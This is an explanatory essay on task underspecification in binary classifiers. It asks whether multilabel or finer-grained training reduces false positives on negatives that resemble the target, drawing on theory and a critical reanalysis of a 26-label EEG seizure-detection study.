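# Task underspecification in classifiers, and whether finer-grained multilabel training reduces spurious false positives

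## What a binary label tells a classifier and what it leaves out

A binary classifier is a model that answers one yes-or-no question about each input, such as whether an X-ray shows a broken hip, or whether a one-minute stretch of EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp) contains the start of a seizure. Inputs for which the right answer is yes are positives, and the thing they contain is the target. All other inputs are negatives, and they usually vary widely. In EEG, they include ordinary sleep, jolts from a patient moving in bed, and spikes, which are brief sharp waves that can resemble a seizure. A negative that shares visible features with the target is a look-alike.

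Classifiers can produce far more false positives on negatives that resemble the target than on other negatives. One explanation is task underspecification, meaning that the labels and data do not determine which of several rules the model should learn. One proposed remedy is to train the same model to also label other classes, including the look-alikes. Researchers disagree about when this works.

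### How a binary label trains a model

In supervised training, developers give a model many examples with the right answer attached, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. The usual loss for a yes-or-no question is binary cross-entropy. For one example it is

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is the label (1 for the target, 0 for anything else), p is the model's estimate of the probability that the target is present, and log is the natural logarithm. Training minimises the average of this loss over the training set. Developers then check the model on held-out data, meaning examples that played no part in training, and keep the version that scores best.

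For a negative, the loss reduces to −log(1 − p). It is about 0.05 for a score of 0.05 and 2.3 for a score of 0.9. The loss depends only on the score, so if a spike and a stretch of quiet sleep are both negatives with a score of 0.9, they have the same loss, and the algorithm pushes both scores down equally hard.

Training with a binary label still penalises high scores on the look-alikes. Suppose a training set has 9,700 negatives, of which 200 are look-alikes, and the model currently gives every look-alike 0.9 and every other negative 0.05. The look-alikes then contribute about 460 to the total loss and the other 9,500 negatives about 487. About a fiftieth of the negatives therefore accounts for nearly half of the loss on negatives, so training strongly pushes the model to lower their scores. But the label doesn't determine how the model does this. It can learn the features that separate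 spikes from seizures, memorise those 200 recordings, or rely on some accident of where they came from. The same drop in scores reduces the loss equally in each case, but only learning the distinguishing features will reliably help with a new patient's spikes.

### What the usual scores hide

A model outputs a probability, so someone has to choose the threshold above which it raises an alarm. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that this choice should depend on how harmful each kind of error is. Their example is a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Operating aggressively whenever the estimate reaches 10% means accepting up to nine such operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour.

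Once the threshold is set, the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of actual negatives that the model classifies as positive. Another common measure, AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random positive above a random negative, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Van Calster and colleagues point out that because AUROC depends only on the ranking, dividing every probability by 100 would leave it unchanged, even though almost no patients would then score high enough to be recommended for surgery.

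Both measures treat the negatives as one pool. Suppose two seizure detectors classify the same 10,000 EEG clips, of which 300 are seizures and 9,700 are negatives, including 200 look-alikes. Each detector catches 270 of the 300 seizures.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| False positives among 200 look-alikes | 160 (80%) | 40 (20%) |
| False positives among 9,500 other negatives | 95 (1.0%) | 215 (2.3%) |
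| False positives among all 9,700 negatives | 255 (2.6%) | 255 (2.6%) |

The two models cannot be distinguished by overall FPR or overall accuracy, but model A is nearly useless at separating seizures from look-alikes, while model B mostly succeeds but makes scattered errors on other negatives. Which model is better depends on where it will be used. If the rates in the table hold, A would raise about 1,680 false alarms and B about 570 on a ward where 2,000 of every 9,700 negatives are look-alikes, but A would be the better model in a clinic with no look-alikes.

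AUROC has the same blind spot, and an identity from McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, makes it easy to see how large the blind spot is. Take each positive in turn, set the threshold at its score, and compute the FPR there. AUROC equals one minus the average of those rates. Every negative has equal weight in an FPR, so AUROC splits in the same proportions as the negatives do:

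AUROC = (200/9,700) × AUROC against look-alikes + (9,500/9,700) × AUROC against the rest

A model could have an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance, when ranking seizures against look-alikes, 0.99 when ranking them against everything else, and 0.98 overall. If the model instead ranked every seizure above every look-alike, its overall AUROC would rise only to 0.99.

A gain of 0.01 in accuracy is hard to distinguish from chance. A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the examples. In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) gathered studies that had retrained the same medical-imaging classifier with different seeds. The standard deviation of AUROC between runs ranged from 0.002 to 0.024. They took 0.01 as typical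 in their simulations and found that, at that level, a one-point difference in accuracy between two methods was likely to mislead, however large the test set. The classification studies behind those estimates had fewer than 200 test cases each, and Sanchez and colleagues expect the variation to shrink on larger sets, though perhaps not within subgroups.

A subgroup is a part of the data evaluated separately, such as children, one type of seizure, or the look-alikes. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. In the invented example, it is 20% for model A and 80% for model B, which makes the difference between them clear. The choice of groups matters. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) distinguishes worst-group accuracy from worst-*class* accuracy, which only compares all the positives with all the negatives.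 Worst-class accuracy is 90% for both models, because both miss 30 seizures and get more than 97% of the negatives right.

In *Let Samples Speak* (2025), a group is a combination of a label and a spurious feature, one that correlates with the target in the training data but does not define it. A model that relies on such a feature is using a shortcut. The look-alikes in the example are roughly such a group, because they are labeled "no" but have the misleading feature.

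Someone has to know a subgroup exists before they can measure a classifier's performance on it. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) used the name hidden stratification for cases where a good average conceals poor performance on an unlabelled subgroup. One of their cases was a hip-fracture detector with an AUROC of 0.994. It found 98.1% of fractures overall, but after a radiologist sorted the fractures by type, they found that it detected only 90.0% of the subtle ones. There were just 38 subtle fractures, so the 90.0% figure is imprecise, but the drop was statistically significant. The information hospitals already record can't always replace this sorting because, according to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), clinically relevant failures do not always correspond to it.

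### Three meanings of "underspecification"

Researchers use the word for a property of a training pipeline, of a dataset, and of a set of labels.

The pipeline sense of underspecification comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022). A pipeline, the whole procedure for training and validating a model, is underspecified when it can return many distinct predictors that score equally well on held-out data. According to the paper, these predictors can behave very differently in use, though developers tend to treat them as interchangeable.

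D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe a test of models that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The team trained the models with different random seeds, then ran them on images from a type of camera that was absent from training. Performance on these images varied more across seeds than expected from the standard tests. The training pipeline had not determined how a model should handle a new camera, so its behavior depended on the seed. One camera type is limited evidence, but D'Amour and Heller report the same pattern in every domain where the team ran the experiment. For example, skin-condition classifiers had stable overall accuracy across seeds, but their accuracy on particular skin types varied.

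The paper distinguishes underspecification from a structural mismatch between training and use. If a shortcut predicts the training labels better than the proper feature does, any pipeline that optimises for predictive accuracy will favour the shortcut, even when rerun with new seeds.

*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) treats underspecification as a property of the dataset. It defines an "underspecification gap" as the difference between the information a dataset provides and the information a model would need to perform as desired. If the birds in a set of photographs always appear against foliage, shape and background predict the label equally well, and a classifier can't learn from more such photographs that it should rely on shape.

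Their cleanest experiment uses collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In training, all four tiles agree with the label, so a model could rely on any of them. At test time, only one tile agrees with the label and the rest are random. An ordinary model scored 99.8% when that tile was the handwritten digit and about 50%, which is chance, when it was any of the other three. The other tiles could also be learned, since models trained directly on the test conditions reached 92.4% on house numbers, 80.8% on clothing and 68.6% on vehicles. The ordinary model had learned to use only the easiest tile, and because all four tiles agreed in the training data, testing it on held-out data of the same kind could not reveal this.

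In *Towards trustworthy seizure onset detection using workflow notes*, Saab, Tang and colleagues (2023) hypothesized that their seizure detector raised false alarms because its task was underspecified. The binary labels put normal activity, movement artifacts and seizure-like abnormalities into a single "non-seizure" class, whereas human readers of EEG learn to tell these apart.

All three senses can describe steps in one process, though each step does not guarantee the next. Merging unlike negatives under one label discards information. The dataset may then lack the information needed to single out the right feature, and the pipeline may return a different model on each run.

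A model can learn the same poor rule every time it is trained, in which case comparing seeds won't reveal the problem. Teney and colleagues saw something close to this with a benchmark of tumour images from several hospitals. They retrained only the final classifier, using the internal features of an existing network. Ordinary training gave 68.4% accuracy at an unseen hospital, with almost no variation between seeds. When they forced a set of twelve classifiers to differ from one another, the best of the set, chosen with hindsight, averaged 81.6%. The same features therefore supported a better rule that ordinary training did not find.

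The link from labels to dataset is even weaker. No training collage shows the four tiles in disagreement, so the data contain no evidence against the shortcut. A seizure dataset with binary labels does contain such evidence, because its spikes are each labeled "not a seizure", which contradicts the rule "raise an alarm at anything spiky". The labels already give the right answer for each of these clips, but they don't indicate that the clips form a group or what they have in common. The case for finer labels depends on whether a model needs that information or would do as well with more binary examples of spikes.

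### Three ways to make labels finer

People describe quite different changes as "finer labels", and they do not act on look-alikes in the same way.

One change is to split the negative class. Instead of "seizure" or "not seizure", each clip gets exactly one of four labels: "seizure", "spike", "movement" or "normal". The model's probabilities for the four labels must sum to one, so any probability it assigns to "spike", which resembles a seizure, is unavailable to "seizure" and the other two labels.

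Another way to make labels finer is to divide the target class. "Seizure" becomes several types of seizure or, in an example from Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, "lung cancer" becomes solid and subsolid tumours. Such labels could plausibly help a model find rare varieties of the target that it would otherwise miss. They don't directly reduce false positives, because negatives that look like the target still share one label with all the other negatives.

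Some experiments divide both the positive and the negative class into subclasses. In *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025) trained models to tell the subclasses apart, then added the subclass probabilities to answer the original yes-or-no question. With cats, dogs, cars and trucks, for example, the probability of "animal" is the probability of "cat" plus that of "dog". A gain in that design could come from dividing either class.

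The last change adds labels that can be true alongside the target, which is multilabel training. A single clip can contain a spike, a movement artifact and a seizure, and the model gives each its own probability. The loss is the sum of one binary cross-entropy term per label:

total loss = loss(seizure) + loss(spike) + loss(movement) + …

When developers score the model on seizures, they use only the seizure probability and ignore the other, auxiliary labels. A higher spike score doesn't force the seizure score down, so the model can, and sometimes should, output 0.9 for both. The spike label can influence the seizure score only indirectly, by changing the internal features that both outputs use. The detector that Saab and colleagues proposed as the remedy works this way, with 26 labels in all.

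Results with exclusive subclasses, whether good or bad, are therefore only indirect evidence about multilabel training. Auxiliary labels also tend to occur together, which exclusive classes cannot do. If spikes accompany most of the seizures in the training data, the features that identify a spike also predict a seizure, and a model that has learned to recognise spikes well could rely more on those features to detect seizures.

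Researchers disagree about that possibility. Saab and colleagues blame the label set, and expect a model trained to label the look-alikes to stop confusing them with the target. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation*, blame correlations in the training data and argue that extra tasks can spread them. For example, a network that learns to recognise both cows and scenery may start using the pasture to predict the cow. Pirovano and colleagues, who tested only mutually exclusive subclasses, say that finer labels can help or hurt, depending on how the classes lie relative to one another in the data, the number of examples, and the size of the model.

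## Why finer labels should help: the argument and the theory

With binary labels, the cross-entropy loss depends only on the seizure score, so it doesn't require a network to represent spikes separately from quiet sleep. If one obvious feature, such as rhythmic activity, separates most seizures from most negatives, the network can classify nearly all its training examples correctly using that feature alone. A network that does this will raise a false alarm when a new patient's spikes are rhythmic.

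To predict spike labels, the network must find features that distinguish spikes from the other negatives, and it can then use those features when it scores seizures. This reduces false positives only if the extra labels make the network learn something that binary training would have left out, and if what it learns lowers the seizure score on look-alikes. Theory supports the first condition well but the second much less.

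### What exclusive subclasses add to the loss

When the subclasses are exclusive, the loss splits into two parts, as Pirovano and colleagues show. Suppose the model gives each clip probabilities for "seizure", "spike" and "normal" that sum to one, and the clip is in fact a spike. The fine-grained loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the true subclass:

fine loss = −log p(spike)

The coarse loss concerns only the yes-or-no question, so it uses the total probability of the negative class:

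coarse loss = −log [p(spike) + p(normal)]

The probability of "spike" equals that total multiplied by the share of the total that goes to "spike". The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so

−log p(spike) = −log [p(spike) + p(normal)] − log [p(spike) / (p(spike) + p(normal))]

or, in words,

fine loss = coarse loss + intra-class loss

The fine loss splits in the same way for any number of subclasses. Over N examples it is −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yᵢₙ log pᵢₙ, where yᵢₙ is 1 if i is the true subclass of example n and 0 otherwise. (Pirovano and colleagues omit the minus sign, which the identity needs.) The intra-class loss is never negative, and it is zero only when all the probability of the correct coarse class is on the correct subclass. If the target class has no subclasses, a true seizure has no intra-class loss, so the fine and coarse losses differ only on negatives.

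Here are three possible outputs for the same spike:

| Seizure | Spike | Normal | Coarse loss | Intra-class loss | Fine loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.357 | 0.154 | 0.511 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.357 | 1.946 | 2.303 |
| 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.050 | 0.154 | 1.204 |

"Seizure" has the same probability in the top two rows, so the coarse loss is 0.357 in both. Binary training therefore penalises a model that recognises the spike as much as one that classifies it as normal activity. The fine loss is more than four times as high when the model gets the subclass wrong, so fine-grained training pushes the network to separate spikes from normal EEG.

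The bottom row shows a limit of this argument. The model now gives "seizure" 0.65, which is a false alarm at a threshold of 0.5, yet the intra-class loss is still 0.154. That loss depends only on how the model divides the negative probability between "spike" and "normal", and the ratio is six to one in both the top and bottom rows. The entire added penalty for the false alarm comes from the coarse loss, which binary training already includes.

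Exclusive outputs compete because they must sum to one, but this competition doesn't reliably help. Networks usually compute such probabilities by exponentiating a raw score for each class and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In the middle row, the intra-class term raises the score for "spike" and lowers the score for "normal" by the same amount. Because "normal" starts with the larger share, their combined probability falls, and a step of 0.1 in each score raises the probability of "seizure" from 0.300 to 0.315. The coarse loss pushes that probability down, but again it does so with or without the extra labels.

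Any reliable benefit must therefore come from the features the network learns while separating the subclasses. Pirovano and colleagues interpret the intra-class loss as a regulariser, a term that steers training towards some of the many solutions that fit the data. They also propose, but have not yet tested, scaling this loss by a number β between 0 and 1, so that the objective ranges from the coarse loss alone (β = 0) to the full fine-grained loss (β = 1).

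### Independent labels interact only through shared layers

The identity does not hold for multilabel training. If a model gives the same spike independent probabilities of 0.3 for seizure, 0.6 for spike and 0.1 for normal, the three binary losses are 0.357, 0.511 and 0.105, for a total of 0.973. Swapping the spike and normal probabilities raises the total to 3.576, but the seizure term stays at 0.357.

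The total loss still includes the binary seizure term, but the other terms no longer divide up the probability of "not a seizure". That probability is 0.7 here, and would still be 0.7 if the model gave spike 0.9 and normal 0.8. A clip can also contain both a spike and a seizure, and then it has no single true subclass whose probability the loss could split into two factors.

If a developer trained a separate network for each label, the spike label would have no effect on the seizure score. *A Flexible Class of Dependence-aware Multi-Label Loss Functions* (2020) notes that researchers often criticise this approach, called binary relevance, for ignoring dependencies between labels. *Auxiliary Tasks in Multi-task Learning* (2018) describes the usual multi-task design, in which the tasks share the early layers of one network and each has its own branch at the end. Only the seizure loss updates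 the seizure branch, but every loss updates the shared layers.

In principle this sharing is unnecessary. Hamming loss, discussed in *From Multi-label Learning to Cross-Domain Transfer* (2022), is the share of individual labels that a model gets wrong. Because it is an average over labels, a developer could minimise the error on each label separately. Yet according to the paper, dozens of published results report gains from modelling labels together. The paper infers that joint modelling can be worthwhile even for labels that show no statistically significant dependence on one another.

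Theoretical work on auxiliary tasks suggests why finer labels should help. *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning* (2026) studies a case in which one network learns to reproduce the outputs of another, with extra tasks available only during training. The target function is exactly learnable, and the extra tasks leave its best solution unchanged, but they alter the course of training and therefore how well the network generalises. *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (2023) describes the effect as a bias towards solutions to the target task that use representations shaped by the auxiliary task, and derives the corresponding penalties on the weights for two simple kinds of network.

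This fits the diagnosis of underspecification well. If many rules fit the seizure labels equally well, a bias towards features that also identify spikes could determine which rule the network learns. Whether that rule is better depends on whether those features help tell a spike from a seizure.

### A setting in which finer labels provably help

The idea that finer labels produce richer features came from experiments. *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) argued that finer labels encourage a network to learn more features than the coarse task needs, and that these extra features improve accuracy on new images. The gain shrank as the number of coarse classes grew, which suggests that yes-or-no classifiers would benefit most.

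*Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a theorem. The paper studies pretraining, in which developers train a network on one task and then continue training it on another (fine-tuning). The theorem compares how well two networks answer the coarse question after learning from the same kind of examples, one with coarse labels and the other with fine labels.

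Their intuition is easiest to follow with cats and dogs. Ear shape distinguishes most cats from most dogs, so a network can classify nearly all the training photographs by ears alone. It then fails on a close-up of fur. If the labels name the breeds, ears are no longer enough, because many breeds of cat have similar ears. The network has to learn each breed's markings, which also identify the animal in the close-up.

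For their proof, Hong and colleagues specify exactly what an input contains. Each input consists of many patches, and each patch is a list of d numbers. There are two coarse classes, each with k equally frequent subclasses. All subclasses of a coarse class share one feature, like the ears, and each subclass also has its own feature, like the markings. All features are equally strong and uncorrelated.

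An easy example contains its common feature and its subclass feature, each in about the same number of patches, and weak random noise in the remaining patches. A hard example contains its subclass feature but not its common feature, along with faint traces of the other class's common feature and one patch of much stronger noise. Both networks train only on easy examples.

The network is small, and each output has its own group of neurons. A neuron responds to a patch when the patch matches the neuron's weights closely enough, and the output is the sum of these responses over all patches. The fine-trained network predicts the coarse class by comparing the highest output among the subclasses of one coarse class with the highest among those of the other.

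The results hold with high probability when d is large:

- With coarse labels, the training loss becomes small and the error rate on new easy examples approaches zero. The error rate on hard examples stays above a fixed positive level, however long training continues within a number of steps polynomial in d.
- With fine labels, the error rate approaches zero on both easy and hard examples.

Each training step uses a fresh batch of examples, so a shortage of data doesn't cause the failure under coarse labels. More easy examples with the same coarse labels would not fix it.

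### How the proof works

Before training, the weights are random, so by chance each feature has a small group of neurons that respond to it. Hong and colleagues show that these neurons remain the feature's detectors throughout training. At the start, the network's total response to a common feature is about the same as to a subclass feature.

Under coarse labels, this balance soon disappears. A detector grows each time its feature appears in a training example that the network doesn't yet classify confidently. The common feature appears in every example of its class, but each subclass feature appears in only one in k of those examples. The common detectors therefore grow about k times as fast as the subclass detectors.

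Growth then slows for all of them, because the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the correct answer. On easy examples, the common feature alone makes it confident. Hong and colleagues show that the response to the common feature levels off at a size proportional to log d. The response to a subclass feature is about k times smaller, so it is at most of order (log d)/k. The theorem assumes that k grows faster than a sufficiently high power of log d, so this response vanishes as d increases, and the trained network can hardly detect subclass features.

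An example with invented numbers shows how this produces a false positive. Suppose k is 50 and the coarse-trained network responds to a common feature with strength 10 and to a subclass feature with strength 0.2. A hard negative contains its own subclass feature at full strength and the target's common feature at 5% of normal strength. Ignoring the noise and the neurons' thresholds, the negative class scores 0.2 and the target scores 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the network predicts the target. In the actual model, the strong noise patch makes such errors less regular, but the network has no reliable signal to counteract the noise.

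Fine labels restore the balance because each subclass has its own output and its own detectors. Every example within a subclass contains both the common feature and the subclass feature, so the detectors for both grow at similar speeds. In the invented example, the network might now respond to both features with strength 10. The hard negative then scores 10 for its own subclass and only 0.5 for the target. The response to the negative's own subclass feature prevents the false positive, and the network developed that response because the labels divided the negatives.

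Hong and colleagues mention that finer labels might also help by making optimisation easier, but they did not analyse this possibility.

### How far the theorem reaches

The hard negative in this model resembles the target only through faint traces, whose strength approaches zero as d grows. A spike on an EEG can resemble a seizure much more closely.

The model does not allow such a spike, because it defines an input as belonging to the target class if any of its feature patches contains the target's common feature, with an exception only for the faint traces. An earlier version of the work, *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2023), explicitly describes the common feature as "unique to samples in class +1". A negative therefore cannot strongly show the target's common feature. If rhythmic activity were the common feature of seizures,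 any clip with clear rhythmic activity would be a seizure, and a detector that relied on clear rhythmic activity would have no false positives.

This matters because strong look-alikes would change the training process that the proof describes. Under coarse labels, the subclass detectors stop growing because the common feature already classifies every training example correctly. If the training set contained rhythmic spikes labelled "not a seizure", rhythm would no longer be enough, and binary training itself would push the network to find another way to classify them. To settle the dispute, the theorem would need to show whether that other way generalises.

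Hong and colleagues acknowledge a related gap, which is that neither network sees any hard examples in training. They describe the theorem as an exaggerated picture of a real tendency. They suggest that a few hard examples may not be enough in practice, because the rarer features are noisier and slower to learn, so a network can overfit to the flaws of a finite dataset before it learns them. This is a plausible defence of finer labels, but they leave it to future work.

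The subclass response vanishes only because k, the number of subclasses, is large, so the proof doesn't apply when a coarse label covers two or three common kinds of input. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested a case like that. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, into five pairs, so that airplanes and dogs had one label and cats and ships had another, and trained an ordinary image network on the merged labels.

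Earlier work suggested that the network would lose the distinction within each pair. Late in training, the final internal representations of examples with the same label usually contract towards a single point, which researchers call neural collapse. Yang and colleagues found five tight clusters, but each contained two smaller clusters that matched the original classes. They used a clustering algorithm to split each large cluster in two, then trained a linear classifier on the representations with the resulting labels. This classifier reached over 93% accuracy on the original ten classes, about what the same network achieves when it trains on all ten labels. The smaller clusters appeared early in training and remained after 1,000 passes through the data.

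So a network can represent subclasses separately even when the loss doesn't require it to, which weakens the simplest argument against binary labels. But the result is compatible with the theorem. With two equally frequent subclasses per label, the proof's reasoning implies that a subclass detector would grow about half as fast as a common-feature detector, which is a modest handicap. Look-alikes that make up 2% of the negatives are closer to k = 50. The merged classes also differed greatly in appearance, and an airplane is easier to tell from a dog than a spike is from some other sharp wave. A separate cluster for spikes also doesn't guarantee a low seizure score, since the final layer may still place that cluster on the wrong side of the boundary.

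The theorem differs from multilabel training in a more important way. To simplify the analysis, Hong and colleagues give each output its own neurons, with no sharing between classes. Finer labels improve the coarse answer only because the network compares the outputs of all the subclasses, whereas a multilabel seizure detector takes the seizure score from the seizure output alone. If someone added an independent spike output to the network in the theorem, the spike label would train only the spike neurons, and the seizure score would not change. The theorem therefore supports finer labels through a mechanism that multilabel training doesn't use, and it leaves out the shared layers that multilabel training depends on.

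One of Hong and colleagues' experiments comes closer. They used ImageNet21k, which has about 12.7 million training images, and a transformer network with layers shared across all labels. Because some images have several labels, they gave the network an independent yes-or-no output for each label. They trained one copy on all 21,843 of the most specific labels and another only on whether the image shows a living thing, then trained both further on the living-thing question. The error rate was 6.56% for the copy that began with specific labels and 7.90% for the other. They ran each version with only one random seed, though a difference of 1.3 points is large for a test set of more than 100,000 images.

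In the same experiment, the copy trained on specific labels moved ahead only after further training had adjusted the whole network to the yes-or-no question. When Hong and colleagues froze the internal layers and trained only a new linear classifier on top, that copy answered 87.5% of the living-thing questions correctly, against 91.7% for the copy trained on the binary label. This complicates the idea that fine labels simply leave better features ready for use. A multilabel detector trains on the target and auxiliary labels together, so it may not need the later adjustment, but this experiment didn't test joint training. It also measured only the overall error rate, so the improvement could be fewer missed living things, fewer false positives, or both.

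## The seizure-detection study: a binary model against a 26-label model

Saab and colleagues tested joint training by training one network to detect seizures and an almost identical one to detect seizures and 25 other things in the same recordings. They then measured false positives separately for several kinds of negative example. The 26-label model was much better at detecting seizures. They say it improved because the extra labels helped it distinguish seizures from look-alikes, but that is less clear.

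### Labels from technicians' notes

The study uses the EEGs that Stanford Hospital and Lucile Packard Children's Hospital recorded from 2006 to 2017, which total 68,920 hours from 12,297 patients. The team cut them into 4,135,225 clips of 60 seconds. Each clip contains 12,000 voltage readings from each of 19 electrodes, and the task is to determine whether a seizure begins in it.

Having experts label four million clips would have cost far too much, so the training labels come from workflow notes, the short, time-stamped comments that technicians, students and doctors in specialist training type when they first look through a recording. Two clinicians on the team read the 1,000 most common notes and chose 26 recurring attributes that are visible on an EEG and relevant to detecting seizures. Simple text patterns then turned the notes into labels. "Sz", "spasm" and "absence" all count as a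 seizure, "mvt" counts as a movement artifact, and a bare "x" counts as an unknown abnormality. The patterns are crude. As printed in the supplement, the seizure pattern would also match "no seizure", and the unknown-abnormality pattern would match an empty note.

A clip gets an event's label only if the event starts in that clip, so the second minute of a long seizure counts as a negative. The labels mark seizure onsets in 26,498 clips, movement artifacts in 16,806 and spikes in 8,942.

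The notes contain many errors. In an earlier study at the same two hospitals, *Weak supervision as an efficient approach for automated seizure detection in electroencephalography* (Saab, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020), a specialist marked every seizure in 112 recordings. Only 37% of the seizures in the notes were real, and the notes included only 45% of the real ones. Technicians are told to flag anything suspicious, and when a patient has many seizures, they often mark just a few.

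The test labels are much better. Two specialist EEG readers reviewed 37,588 clips (626 hours) and found seizures in 1,244 of them. No patient in the test set appears in the note-labelled training set.

### More data, then more labels

Both models use S4, a network made of filters that read the signal one step at a time. Each filter keeps a hidden state x, a running summary that it updates with every new reading u and converts into an output y:

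x₍ₖ₊₁₎ = A xₖ + B uₖ

yₖ = C xₖ + D uₖ

Training sets the values of A, B, C and D. The network has four layers of 128 filters, and it averages its final outputs over the minute before converting them into class probabilities. The 26-label version has 379,000 parameters and the binary version 366,000, so size is unlikely to explain much of the difference between them.

Because seizure onsets make up 0.6% of the training clips, Saab and colleagues sampled positives with a 25-to-1 bias. They drew up to 150,000 clips per round for 200 rounds and kept the version of the network with the best AUROC on validation data. If each seizure clip was 25 times as likely to be drawn as any other clip, about 13% of the draws were seizures, and the network trained on each seizure clip about 160 times and each negative about six times.

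The first experiment changed only the training data and kept the labels binary. A model trained on 16,058 expert-labelled clips, 408 of them with a seizure onset, had an AUROC of 73.3 (out of 100). A model trained on 4,097,637 clips with labels from the notes reached 85.6. The 12.3-point gain came despite the errors in the notes and without auxiliary labels.

The second experiment kept the large training set and added the other labels. AUROC rose from 85.6 to 91.5. This 5.9-point gain is the only part of the improvement that is relevant to task underspecification.

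### Which patients and seizures gained

The binary model did worst on children and on focal spike-and-wave seizures, and these two groups gained the most from the extra labels.

| AUROC | Binary model | 26-label model | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clips | 85.6 | 91.5 | 2 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Adults outside intensive care | 89.4 | 91.7 | 0.036 |
| Adults in intensive care | 88.5 | 94.0 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Children | 82.9 | 91.2 | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ |
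| Focal spike-and-wave seizures | 84.3 | 92.0 | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Evolving rhythmic slowing | 89.8 | 93.2 | 0.10 |
| Generalized spike-and-wave seizures | 85.5 | 90.0 | 0.11 |

The gap between adults as a whole and children shrank from 6.5 points to 1.5. Two seizure types showed no statistically significant improvement, but their estimated gains of 3.4 and 4.5 points were at least as large as the 3.3-point gain for adults. The expert-labelled data contain only 81 and 53 seizures of these types, too few to distinguish gains of this size from none.

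The p-values probably overstate the certainty. They come from DeLong's test, which treats clips as independent even though many come from the same patients. The test also doesn't account for variation between training runs, and Saab and colleagues report no repeat runs for this comparison. If runs varied as much as in the most variable study that Sanchez and colleagues gathered, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 3.4 points, and a gain of 5.9 points would be less than two standard deviations. At the level of variation they treat as typical, the same gain would be more than four standard deviations. The overall gain is therefore probably real, but the ranking of the subgroups is much less certain.

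### False positives on the look-alikes

The argument for task underspecification depends on which negatives the binary model gets wrong. Its false positive rate was 0.08 across all clips. The rate was highest for three attributes, all of them abnormalities: "mislabeled seizure" (0.27), unknown abnormality (0.15) and slowing (a slower-than-normal rhythm).

With 26 labels, the FPR fell to 0.02 overall and to 0.08 on unknown abnormalities. Saab and colleagues also report an 8-point drop on abnormal non-seizure clips. They appear to mean the "mislabeled seizure" group, whose FPR would then be about 0.19.

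| FPR | Binary model | 26-label model | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clips | 0.08 | 0.02 | 75% |
| Unknown abnormality | 0.15 | 0.08 | 47% |
| Mislabeled seizure | 0.27 | about 0.19 | about 30% |

These numbers don't fit the explanation well. If the extra labels had helped mainly by teaching the model to tell look-alikes from seizures, false positives on look-alikes should have fallen proportionally more than the overall rate. They fell by 7 or 8 points, while the overall rate fell by 6. The gap between the false-positive rate on unknown abnormalities and the overall rate went from 7 points to 6, which may be no change at all given the rounding. The binary model was about twice as likely to raise a false alarm on an unknown abnormality as on an average negative, and the 26-label model was four times as likely, so its remaining errors are more concentrated on look-alikes. A ward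 with many abnormal EEGs would still benefit, since it would have about half as many false alarms on those clips.

AUROC offers another check because it is an average over the negatives. At most 25,748 clips, or 0.6% of the total, have notes of spikes or movement. If the test set has a similar mix, the largest possible improvement on these clips would raise the overall AUROC by 0.6 points. That would require the binary model to rank all of them above every seizure and the 26-label model to rank them all below. The actual gain was 5.9 points, so most of it must have come from other clips. Some of those surely contain spikes or movement that nobody wrote down, and the test set may have a different mix. Look-alikes could therefore account for more of the gain than this suggests, but the annotated ones alone cannot explain all of it.

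Saab and colleagues also plotted the two networks' internal representations and found that abnormal clips form tighter clusters in the 26-label model. A network that has learned to predict those abnormalities would probably form such clusters even if its seizure output did not use them.

### A threshold that does not add up

There is a problem with the false positive rates themselves. According to the methods, the team chose each model's threshold so that the share of clips it called seizures matched the true share. Under that rule, the number of false positives must equal the number of missed seizures, because every wrong alarm takes the place of a seizure that the model failed to flag. The test set has 1,244 seizure clips and 36,344 negatives. Even a model that missed every seizure would have an FPR of only

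1,244 / 36,344 = 0.034

The reported 0.08 is more than twice this ceiling.

The models may have been tested on only part of the expert-labelled data, because the team had set some of it aside for training and validation in the first experiment, but this wouldn't explain the figure. The training portion used 408 of the seizure clips, leaving 836. Even if all 836 were in a test portion of about 15,000 clips (40% of the total), the ceiling would be only 0.059.

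The threshold for the binary model must therefore have come from somewhere else, perhaps from data with a higher share of seizures. The 26-label model's false positive rate (FPR) of 0.02 is possible under the stated rule, but on the full set it would mean that the model missed about 58% of the seizures. If the two models had different recall (the share of seizures detected), their FPRs are not comparable, because a higher threshold lowers the FPR on every kind of negative, whatever the network has learned.

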